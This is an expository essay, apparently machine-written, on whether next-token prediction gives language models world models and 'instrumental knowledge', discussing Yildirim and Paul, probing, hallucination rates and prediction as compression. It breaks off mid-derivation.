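# Instrumental knowledge in language models: does next-word prediction produce models of the world?

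## How language models are trained and what a world model is

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most of their training consists of predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code, which doesn't directly test knowledge of the world. Yet the trained models answer questions about physics, places and people, often correctly. One explanation is that a network can become good at prediction only by building an internal model of the things people write about. Another is that it learns a huge number of patterns in wording that happen to give right answers. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, call what language models gain "instrumental knowledge", and ask how much of it is also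 "worldly" knowledge, the kind that rests on a model of the world. Testing any answer requires some understanding of how training works and a definition of "world model" strict enough that a network could fail to meet it.

### Next-token prediction

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them slightly over many examples to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task.

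For a language model the task concerns tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The vocabulary can be large: the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually full account of how one family of six models came about, gives 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest model. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every entry in the list. After "To be or not to", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "be". The usual loss for a text of $n$ tokens is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next:

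$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss on a token is one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, about ten bits if the probability was one in a thousand, and zero if the model gave it a probability of one. Spreading the probability evenly over K2-Horizon's whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 18 bits per token. The formula doesn't take truth into account, so if people often write something false, a model lowers its loss by giving the falsehood a higher probability. The loss is the same however the model arrived at its probabilities.

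To produce text, the model picks a likely next token, appends it, and runs again on the lengthened sequence.

The dominant design for language models is the transformer, whose central mechanism is attention. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how it works. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This initial vector is the same in every context. At each layer, attention then updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens (in text prediction, the earlier ones), giving more weight to those that are more relevant in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the vector for "it" include information from "class". The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and vectors of 6,144 numbers. Researchers who look inside a language model usually study these vectors.

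The context window is the longest run of tokens that a model can take in at once. K2-Horizon's developers began with windows of 8,192 tokens and extended the largest model's window to about half a million in later stages. Information from the training data that isn't in the window can affect a prediction only through the model's weights.

### Pretraining and later training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, trains a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and its developers credit this stage with most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language. The text now includes synthetic data as well as human writing; the developers' own programs generated about 10 trillion tokens of the K2-Horizon family's pretraining data. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly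 but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Later training changes the target. Developers usually start by having the model imitate example conversations. They may then ask people to rank the model's answers, and use the rankings to adjust its weights toward the kind of answer people prefer. Human judgments, including judgments about accuracy, then help shape the network. Another method uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, on tasks with checkable answers. K2-Horizon worked in a software sandbox, used a search engine or talked with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome, and training made successful behavior more likely. The developers ran this process separately for five domains, including search and scientific reasoning, merged the five resulting networks into one, and finished with another round of imitation.

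Current commercial systems are generally trained on both human preferences and checkable tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 mentions "substantial post-training" and paid workers who help improve the company's models by choosing between responses.

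This history limits what we can conclude from a chatbot's good answers. If GPT-6 Astra solves a mechanics problem, the ability may come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both, so the success is weak evidence about what next-token prediction produces by itself. Success by Gemini 3 Pro is even weaker evidence, because its pretraining data included images, audio and video. Base models, and small networks trained only to predict, give clearer evidence.

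The opposite mistake is to infer that a language model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or represent anything, because it was trained to predict tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The inference ignores the later training, and it mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the network learned to compute. Training for one objective can produce other abilities, much as evolution produced sight by selecting for reproduction.

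### World models as structure-preserving representations

The idea of a world model goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. In the sense relevant to instrumental knowledge, a world model is an internal representation whose elements and relations correspond to those of some part of the world. Such a representation is called homomorphic, or structure-preserving.

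A floor plan is a simple case. Suppose the scale is 1 to 50. In the room, the door is four meters from the window and two meters from the sofa; on paper, eight centimeters and four centimeters separate the corresponding marks. Let $h$ be the rule that takes each thing in the room to its mark on the plan. Then for any two things $a$ and $b$,

$$d_{\text{paper}}(h(a), h(b)) = \tfrac{1}{50}\, d_{\text{floor}}(a, b)$$

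The marks on a floor plan can represent a door or a sofa without looking like one, as long as they stand in the same relations to each other as the real objects do. Those relations let someone work out on paper whether a bed will fit along the wall, without moving the bed.

The match can be partial in more than one way. The plan leaves out colors and heights, so a lamp hanging over a table has the same position on paper as the table. A homomorphism may merge things like this, but an isomorphism, which is stricter, may not. A plan can also be wrong in places. If the owner has moved one wall since the architect drew it, the plan is wrong about two rooms but still a good guide to the rest of the house. So whether a system has a world model is rarely a yes-or-no question. Zhu (2026) also allows for partial models in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describing a model as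 capturing selected properties that suit its purpose, as a model of the atmosphere does for weather forecasting.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define a world model in a way that experimenters can test. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera feeds images to a neural network. There are two ways to mark the robot's position on a floor plan. A person can look at the room and mark the position directly, or an experimenter can read it off the network's internal activity as the network processes the camera image. The network contains a world model if the two positions match, or nearly match, since trained networks are seldom exact. Both the marking and the reading must be simple procedures. Otherwise an experimenter could use a sufficiently elaborate calculation to extract almost anything from a network and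 wrongly credit the network with the result.

This definition requires only that the network represent the current state, meaning the facts about a situation that determine what can happen next. Other researchers require more. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that ranks models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, a look-up table returns only stored answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the sun were five percent heavier. Yildirim and Paul's standard falls toward this demanding end, since they require a world model to capture, at an abstract level, the causes at work in the real process.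 Millière and Buckner start from a minimal definition and leave open whether the model must also be coherent across its whole domain and whether the system must be able to run it "offline" to try out possible futures before acting.

The phrase also has two other uses, both for a whole system rather than something inside one. In reinforcement learning, a world model is a simulator that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, so that an agent can practice without acting in the real environment. The phrase is also used for video generators. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from a company that builds such systems, warns that the buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but fall apart when someone tries to drive through the city below. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains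 that realistic footage does not guarantee that the generator has kept track of hidden state or causal structure. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) excludes text-to-video generation from the category altogether. As Li and colleagues point out, a network called a world model need not contain one in the structure-preserving sense. The dispute over language models is about that internal sense, so the realism of generated video has little bearing on it.

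### Heuristics that give the same answers

The rival hypothesis is that a network gets its right answers from heuristics, rules of thumb that work in familiar cases without representing the whole state. One robot vacuum might clean a living room faultlessly by following rules such as "turn left after the dark rug", and another by using a floor plan. An observer could not tell which was which in that room until someone removed the rug and the first robot lost its way.

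Machine learning has produced many systems like the first sort of robot. Mitchell recalls a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It treated a ruler as a sign of malignancy, because the training photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. A language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence follows from another was relying on how many words the two shared, and it did much worse on sentences where that cue did not help. A system that played the video game Breakout very well failed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels.

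Even perfect performance does not exclude the hypothesis. A programmer could write a look-up table that gives the right board position for every sequence of moves in tic-tac-toe, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A network can also contain both a world model and heuristics, as a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello appears to. So when a network's internal activity matches the world imperfectly, a world model may explain part of its behavior and heuristics the rest.

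### Probes, interventions and the conditions for representation

Researchers can separate the hypotheses by changing the cases, as with the paddle, or by looking inside the network. The standard tool for looking inside is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen fact from the network's internal activity. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb must agree with "keys" although "cabinet" is nearer. The experimenter runs many sentences through the model, records the vectors at some layer, and trains the probe to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe then does well on new sentences, the activity carries that information.

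A successful probe is a modest finding by itself, because vectors with thousands of entries contain so many patterns that the probe may pick out a fact the network never uses. The information may also have been in the input already. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain rough geometric traces of relations such as that between a country and its capital, even without a neural network. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple probe could not find it in the raw input, and "emergent" only if it could not be read just as simply from the output. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry has to encode mood, so finding mood inside it would not show an emergent world model.

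In an intervention, the experimenter goes further and changes the network's internal activity to see how the output changes. Li and colleagues illustrate their definition with an early case from 2017, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers held that unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. A later paper questioned how much the unit contributes to prediction, but its results were unclear. Similarly, erasing information about singular and plural from a language model's internal activity makes it worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

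Philosophers commonly set two conditions for calling an internal state a representation of something. The information condition, which probes test, is that the state reliably carries information about the thing. The use condition, which interventions test, is that the system draws on that information, so that changing the state changes behavior in a way that makes sense given what the state is about. A floor plan locked in a drawer meets only the information condition, because no one is using it.

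A representation must also be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difficulty with a frog whose nerve cells fire at flies and sometimes at bees. If the firing stands for whatever causes it, then it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. To count firing at bees as an error, we need an account of what the firing is *supposed* to track. On most theories, this depends on the job for which evolution, or training in a network's case, kept the state. Given such a standard, researchers can test for error. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural" from the model's activity at that moment. If shifting the activity toward "singular" corrects the verb, that is good but not conclusive evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject.

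The appeal to history is easy to make for grammar, because predicting the next token directly rewards keeping track of singular and plural, but it is contested for facts outside language. Patrick Butlin has doubted that next-token prediction could give internal states the function of tracking the world, since the task rewards only matching text. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training can supply that function, because human raters favor factually accurate answers and so select internal states for their contribution to accuracy. On their account, a base model and the chatbot made from it could carry the same information in the same vectors, but only the chatbot's vectors would clearly count as about the world.

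## Knowledge gained by prediction and knowledge of the world

Worldly knowledge, as the Yale psychologist Yildirim and philosopher Paul use the term, requires using a model of the world to grasp the real things and processes a statement is about. Their example is that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. Most people can see this without having tried either. They use a mental model of how objects move and respond to forces to picture the ball resting on the box's flat top, and the box tipping as the ball rolls out from under it.

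Yildirim and Paul take this to be the ordinary kind of knowledge, which philosophers have long tried to analyze. On the textbook analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. These three conditions are not quite enough. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true and justified belief, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge, because the clock was right by luck.

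Language models fit this analysis badly. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that the models summarize and translate impressively but have no beliefs or justification and do not evaluate truth. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, compared several standard definitions of knowledge and found that research on language models uses the word inconsistently. Yildirim and Paul instead grant the models a separate kind of knowledge and ask how much of the ordinary kind it includes.

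### From abilities to an instrument

Yildirim and Paul's September 2023 preprint defines instrumental knowledge as knowledge of true propositions that a system has because of its abilities. To show such knowledge about the ball and the box, a language model must infer the right answer from a question in ordinary language. It must also handle a wide range of other tasks, giving answers that are often roughly true and relevant. A talking toy with one recorded sentence about balls and boxes would not meet this standard, even if the sentence were true.

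In the journal version of March 2024, Yildirim and Paul instead define instrumental knowledge as "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". Whether a system has it now depends on how the system arrives at its answers. A ship's officer who reads the depth of the water from an echo sounder knows the depth through an instrument, and that knowledge is only as reliable as the sounder. On this view, a language model's instrument is its ability to generate the next word.

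A thought experiment published by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 shows why the change matters. Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Blockhead has every conversational ability, so it would count as having knowledge under a definition that mentioned only abilities. The preprint partly avoids this problem because it also suggests that a model's performance depends on working out what kind of task a text poses, which Blockhead never does. The journal definition excludes Blockhead directly, because Blockhead retrieves whole replies instead of generating them word by word. Real language models also differ from Blockhead. Millière and Buckner point out that these models memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorize is limited and they produce text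 that appears nowhere in their training data.

A model has both instrumental and worldly knowledge if it answers by generating words and a world model inside the network guides its choice of words. Yildirim and Paul expect the worldly part to be small in most realistic settings, because they suspect that a detailed world model improves performance on the usual training tasks too little to justify the resources it requires.

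### Inferring what a text asks for

On their account, the main source of instrumental knowledge is task structure, the pattern in a text that indicates what kind of answer fits. The idea comes from Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2019 described the text of the internet as a vast collection of unlabeled tasks. For example, an article followed by "TL;DR" is a summarizing task, and an English sentence next to its French translation is a translation task. Radford and colleagues speculated that a model might have to identify the task to predict the next word accurately.

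A little probability shows why. Let $x$ be the text so far, $w$ a possible next word, and $\tau$ a possible task. Then

$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid x)\, P(w \mid x, \tau)$$

Suppose the text is "The cat sleeps. Le chat", and the next word is "dort", French for "sleeps". A model that uses only the fact that the second sentence is French and about a cat might give "dort" a probability of 0.05, since many other words could follow. Suppose another model gives a probability of 0.9 to the text being a translation, and would give "dort" a probability of 0.95 in that case and 0.05 otherwise. Its overall probability for "dort" is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$, which reduces the loss on that word from about 4.3 bits to about 0.2. Training therefore rewards a network for picking up on the task, even though nobody has told it that translation exists. The network can achieve this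 lower loss without computing the sum explicitly, as long as it produces similar probabilities.

Yildirim and Paul also use translation as their example of a skill that may need very little worldly knowledge. Most progress in machine translation came from better statistics, and little from programs that tried to analyze meaning. A language model might likewise learn how words, phrases and whole paragraphs in one language correspond to those in another, without connecting either language to a common picture of the physical world. This is easier to accept on theories of meaning such as conceptual role semantics, which holds that a word gets its meaning directly from its relations to other words and concepts, and only indirectly from its connection to things.

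Translation sometimes seems to require knowledge of things. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave a famous example, "The box was in the pen," said of a toy box that a child had lost and then found. To choose the right word for "pen" in another language, a translator has to see that it means an enclosure for a child. Bar-Hillel thought that no machine could do this without knowing how big boxes and pens are. But a statistical system can get the sentence right if "toy" and "box" tend to appear near the word for an enclosure in its training text. It would have inferred the task and translated the sentence correctly without representing anything about size. Such a system might still mistranslate "pen" in a story about an enormous fountain pen with a box inside it.

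Yildirim and Paul think that instrumental knowledge includes more than a command of language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller warned in 2020 that fluent text is no evidence of understanding, because a system trained only on the form of language has no access to its meaning. Yildirim and Paul accept the warning, but they think that pretrained models pick up "bits and pieces" of knowledge beyond grammar and word patterns. One of their reasons is that fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, changes only certain output stages of the network, so it can hardly account for everything a chatbot can do. This argument fits present practice poorly, because developers now put models through long stages of reinforcement learning. Their other, stronger reason is that a base model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights,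 so at least some of the ability to recognize and carry out tasks must come from pretraining.

### The ball, the box, the sphere and the cube

In 2023 Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, their ball-and-box question ten times. Each time, it answered that balancing the ball on the box is easier. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it answered in eight of ten tries that balancing a cube on a sphere is easier.

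The two questions describe the same physical situation, so a system that turned either pair of words into a model of a round object and a flat-sided one would give the same answer to both. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 instead inferred that its task was to compare how plausible two phrases are, and that it judged plausibility from the complicated patterns of how such words occur together. This would work for common phrases, where the model has a good estimate of the patterns, but less well for rarer ones, such as phrases about balancing spheres on cubes, which people write about less often than balls and boxes.

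The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment can't establish it. The correct option came first in both questions, so a habit of picking the first or the last option would not produce the result. The gap between ten correct answers and at most two is too large to be due to chance. However, repeating a question ten times measures only how stable the answer to that question is, so it does not show what GPT-4 would have answered about a marble and a brick. A proper test would need many pairs of words and a measure of how often each phrase appears in the training data.

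A wrong answer could also come from a system that does have a model of the physics. Millière and Buckner borrow from cognitive science the distinction between performance, what a system does on a task, and competence, its underlying capacity. A system can succeed without the relevant capacity, or have it and fail because something unrelated interferes. In *Going Whole Hog*, a book defending the view that language models have minds, Cappelen and Dever (2025) warn against inferring from poor performance that a system has no mental capacities, which they call the performance-existence fallacy. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the cube and sphere example proves that GPT-4 knew nothing, but it is less effective against Yildirim and Paul, who ask how much of GPT-4's knowledge rested on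 a world model. A switch from right to wrong answers when only the wording changes is directly relevant to that question.

The result is about GPT-4. Developers have since changed both the size of their models and how they train them, so it is no guide to how a model of late 2026 would answer. A correct answer today would also show little if the model was trained on the published example. The method of keeping the physical situation fixed while changing the words is still useful, provided the experimenter uses new words each time.

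### Truth, instrumental belief and reliable use

Paul has since extended the idea beyond language models in *Instrumental knowledge in animals and machines*, an article for *The Journal of Neuroscience*. By January 2026 the account had three conditions, which closely follow the textbook analysis of knowledge. The statement must be true, the system must have an instrumental belief in it, and the system's reliable use of its instrument must justify that belief.

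Paul's example is the Koraku-en, a Japanese landscape garden. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot where it is, and the chatbot correctly answers that it is in Okayama. Instrumental belief takes the place of ordinary belief here. Going by the 2023 definition, this might mean that the model can infer the statement when a question calls for it and can also handle other tasks, such as planning a day trip that includes the garden. Justification depends on how the model produced the answer. If the model is reliable about the locations of well-known places, the answer can count as knowledge. If it would have named some city for any garden, even an invented one, it was right only by luck. A model that matched names loosely could give the wrong city, because Tokyo has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen.

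A chatbot could meet all three conditions for the sentence about Okayama without representing the garden. Someone who has walked around the garden has worldly knowledge of it, and can point toward the castle across the river or work out a shortcut when a path is closed. A chatbot that meets the three conditions may be unable to do either.

A thermostat responds to temperature very reliably but does not have instrumental knowledge, so reliability alone is not enough for such knowledge. The requirement of a wide range of abilities helps explain why. A thermostat has a single response, which its maker fixed in advance, and it can't work out from its input what anyone wants to know. It also doesn't use anything as an instrument, since it is itself an instrument for the person who reads or sets it.

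Testimony is a harder case. Most people who know that the Koraku-en is in Okayama have never been there; they heard it from someone or read it in a guidebook. Many know almost nothing else about it, yet it would be odd to deny that they know where it is. So ordinary knowledge does not always rest on a detailed world model. Yildirim and Paul allow for this when they write that worldly knowledge includes "much of" what people ordinarily know.

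A language model's training text consists largely of testimony. Someone reading a guidebook to gardens takes the author's word for what they are like, and can wonder whether the author ever visited. Next-token training has no step at which a writer is trusted or questioned, since it raises the probability of whatever people tend to write. The model's reliability about gardens therefore depends on how truthful the writers were and how well word generation combines what they wrote.

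The same question arises for the person who reads the chatbot's answer. The philosopher Edward Craig distinguished between being told something by a person and being able to tell something by observing that person. A friend can tell us the time, for example, whereas we learn it from a clock by observing the clock. If a chatbot has knowledge of its own, it may be closer to the friend. If it doesn't, people can still learn from it as they do from a clock, as long as it is reliable.

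Paul bases justification on reliable use and so sides with reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain why. Hila (2025) concludes in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that the models come close to reliabilist justification but lack reflective justification, in which a subject examines its own grounds for belief. Cappelen and Dever go further than Paul and hold that language models have evidence that justifies their beliefs.

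### How often models guess

Researchers can measure reliability, at least roughly. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual knowledge with AA-Omniscience and reports what it calls a "hallucination rate". *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

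These numbers are easy to misread. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. The firm looks only at the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. If $c$ is the share of all questions that the model gets right and $h$ is the hallucination rate, then the share of all questions that it gets wrong is $h(1-c)$. What matters for Paul's condition is how often an answer is right, given that the model offers one:

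$$r = \frac{c}{c + h(1-c)}$$

This depends on $c$ as well as $h$. The table below gives $r$ for two values of $c$ assumed for illustration.

| Model | Hallucination rate $h$ | Answers that are right if $c$ = 50% | Answers that are right if $c$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 67% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% | 99% |

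On hard questions, where a model knows only half the answers, the tendency to guess makes a large difference. More than a third of the answers from a model with Astra's rate would be wrong, compared with about one in 25 from a model with Argon's. The difference is smaller on easier questions. A model can also lower its rate by declining more often, without learning anything new, so a low rate is not a sign of wide knowledge. A lucky guess counts as correct in a test like this, although it would not count as knowledge on Paul's account.

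This exposes what philosophers call the generality problem, a difficulty for any account that appeals to reliability. A single answer comes from many processes: next-word generation in general, next-word generation about Japan, next-word generation about the locations of famous gardens. Each may have a different rate of success. If the relevant process is next-word generation about anything, a model that often guesses looks like a poor instrument, even on a question it would almost never get wrong. If the process is so narrow that it covers only one question, any correct answer looks perfectly reliable. The natural middle course is to judge a model topic by topic. A model could then have instrumental knowledge of where the Koraku-en is but not of who designed a minor garden in the next town, although it states both answers with equal confidence.

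A person who asks a model a question is in a worse position than someone who tests the model. If they can't tell which topics the model is reliable about, they may get a true answer from a good process and still have no particular reason to trust the answer.

### Whether a tool can have knowledge

In the journal definition, the model is the user and next-word generation is the instrument. Goddu, Noë and Thompson disagree in *LLMs don't know anything*, a short reply from 2024. They think the model is the instrument and the user is a human being. A map, they point out, doesn't know how to get home, and an abacus isn't good at arithmetic. People need knowledge to make and use maps, but the map has none, and it isn't ignorant either, because it has nowhere to go.

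They argue that these tasks belong to people. A language model summarizes or translates because people want summaries and translations, and its answers are true and relevant only by the standards of the people who read them. They call ChatGPT "a pretend subject", which real subjects designed to seem like one of them. Since a model isn't an agent, they conclude, it can't do anything and so can't know anything.

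A common response is that "it is only a tool" is a bad argument in general. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of dismissal the "just an X" fallacy. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it doesn't follow that it is *just* that and has no value. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff similarly argue that people who call models "just next-token predictors" rarely specify which critical capacity the models lack. Being useful to someone else also doesn't exclude having knowledge. A mountain guide knows the way even though the client chose the destination.

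This response works better against the slogan than against Goddu and colleagues, who name what is missing. They say the guide has a life apart from the job, and can get lost, be afraid and want to go home. They hold that knowledge belongs to beings that act for themselves in this way, which is the point in dispute. In their short letter they mostly assert this and cite work elsewhere. The comparison with a map does not settle it, because a map also differs from a language model in other ways. A map cannot give a relevant answer to a new question in a new form, and an abacus cannot detect whether its user wants a sum or a translation. A defender of Yildirim and Paul could say that these differences are the whole reason for granting a model a kind of knowledge that maps and abacuses lack.

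The spread of AI agents since 2024 gives some reason to doubt the claim that models "do not really do anything at all". A model that runs code, searches the web and changes its approach when a command fails is doing something in an ordinary sense of the word. But Goddu and colleagues could reply that the goal came from a user or developer, and that nothing is at stake for the model if it fails.

Their other objection concerns the term itself. In psychology, "instrumental" already describes what an animal learns about the results of its own actions. A rat that presses a lever and gets food comes to connect the two. Psychologists can test what it has learned by making the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then giving the rat access to the lever again. If the rat now presses less, it was pressing for the sake of the food, and not merely out of habit. This kind of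 knowledge is about what one's own behavior brings about. Predicting what comes next in a sequence is nearly the opposite, so in the view of Goddu and colleagues Yildirim and Paul have given the name of active learning to a passive kind. (They add that no amount of prediction can yield an understanding of causes, which is a claim about what models can learn and not about the word.)

The objection is correct about usage, and readers from psychology should keep the two senses apart, but the idea itself does not depend on the name. The two senses have also become closer in practice. Next-token prediction on a fixed collection of text gives a model no experience of consequences, but reinforcement learning scores outcomes, which is closer to what happens to the rat. This does not settle whether a model trained in this way would pass anything like the test with the spoiled food.

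Paul and Yildirim replied in the same journal later in 2024, in a letter subtitled "new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge". The subtitle matches a claim in their original article, which describes the present as a "Kuhnian moment", after Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who studied how scientific revolutions change the meaning of basic concepts. If language models are forcing a change in what people take knowledge to involve, then an argument that models lack knowledge in the established sense does not count against the proposal. Yildirim and Paul claim only that models may have a new kind of knowledge, and they leave open how far it overlaps with the established kind.

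If the models' knowledge is of a new kind, as this reply implies, then saying that they "have knowledge" is partly a decision about how to use a word, and Goddu and colleagues are free to decide otherwise. But the two sides can't settle by decision whether a model's answers rest on anything like a world model. Yildirim and Paul are themselves cautious on that question, and in 2023 they called the step from word prediction to causal models of the world "a leap of faith".

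### Fluency, libraries and belief

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2024) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and statistical regularities, such as subject-verb agreement. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. The distinction is based on the human brain, where the regions that process language are largely separate from those that handle other kinds of thought. A person with severe damage to the language regions may lose the ability to form sentences but still do arithmetic or play chess.

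Mahowald and colleagues use the distinction to warn against two mistakes. The first is to infer that a system that is good at language must be good at thinking. People made this mistake even with Eliza, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned its users' statements into questions. The second is to infer that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language. A chatbot might fail at common-sense reasoning and still have learned English grammar very well.

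Instrumental knowledge goes beyond formal competence but can fall well short of functional competence. A model that recognizes a request for a summary and writes a good one has done more than follow the rules of English. But GPT-4 wrote grammatical sentences about both the ball and the sphere, correctly inferred that the question called for a comparison, and then got one comparison wrong. In Mahowald and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of functional competence. Yildirim and Paul's terms describe the failure more precisely, because they separate working out the task from modeling the objects the task is about.

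The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as cultural technologies, like writing, printing, libraries and internet search. These technologies let people pass on what others have discovered, and some have changed whole societies. We judge a library by whether its books are accurate and whether visitors can find the right one, and it makes little sense to ask whether the library itself knows geography. Gopnik's view is close to that of Goddu and colleagues, but it gives a better idea of what the models are good for, and it fits the importance of testimony in their training. On this view, a correct answer about the Koraku-en passes on, in an unusual way, what people have written about the garden.

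Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examined this picture in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). An obvious objection is that language models write new sentences, which libraries don't do. Lederman and Mahowald think a defender can answer this, because new text can inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. They find new names harder to explain. A model working on a large program might find a fault that nobody has noticed, name it "the midnight bug", and go on using the name correctly. No earlier writer used those words for that fault, so the connection between the name and the fault can't come from the training text. When a person introduces a name, it refers to a thing because the person intends it to. If the model's name also refers, perhaps the model has intentions too.

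Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well, whatever goes on inside it. An interpretationist can therefore say that the model intended to name the fault, if that best explains what it did. Lederman and Mahowald stress that the view does not require consciousness and is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reaches a related but more guarded position, that the everyday habit of explaining chatbots' behavior by their beliefs and desires gives some reason to think they have them, though contrary evidence could still defeat that reason.

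Interpretationists attribute more to language models than Paul does. Paul's account requires only instrumental belief, so one can accept that a chatbot knows where the Koraku-en is without deciding whether it believes anything in the way people do. The two views also differ on simple devices. In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that it can be legitimate to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, such as that the room is too cold. An interpretationist who disagrees has to show that ascribing the belief adds nothing to an explanation in terms of springs and switches. Paul can deny that the thermostat has such a belief without settling that question, but has to explain what makes a belief instrumental and which of a model's many internal and external states count as instrumental beliefs.

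## What accurate prediction requires a model to represent

Pretraining rewards a language model only for giving a high probability to the next token. Some researchers think that doing this well enough requires understanding the world. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in 2023 that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Two mathematical results support part of this view, though neither goes as far as Sutskever's claim. Information theory shows that predicting a text well and compressing it well are the same task. A field called computational mechanics shows which differences between histories a perfect predictor must remember.

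### Loss as code length

Suppose a weather diary has one word for each day, independently "dry" with probability 3/4 or "wet" with probability 1/4. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, can store the diary using any predictor of the next word. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each word a share equal to its predicted probability, so "dry" gets 0 to 0.75 and "wet" gets 0.75 to 1. If the first word is "dry", the program keeps the interval from 0 to 0.75 and divides it in the same proportions. If the second word is "wet", it keeps 0.5625 to 0.75. At the end it stores a single binary number inside the final interval. Anyone with the same predictor can recover the diary by checking, step by step, which share contains the number.

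The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the words that occurred. Picking out a number in an interval of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits, so a text of $n$ tokens takes

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) = nL$$

bits, plus one or two for the whole text. Here $L$ is the training loss, which is therefore the average number of bits per token needed to store the text. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out, developers who train a model in the ordinary way are already training it to compress as much as possible.

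The loss has a floor. Let $Q$ be the probabilities with which the source really produces each token, and $P$ the model's probabilities. Since $-\log_2 P = -\log_2 Q + \log_2 (Q/P)$, averaging over the text that the source produces gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log_2 P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[-\log_2 Q]}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\log_2 \frac{Q}{P}\right]}_{\text{excess}}$$

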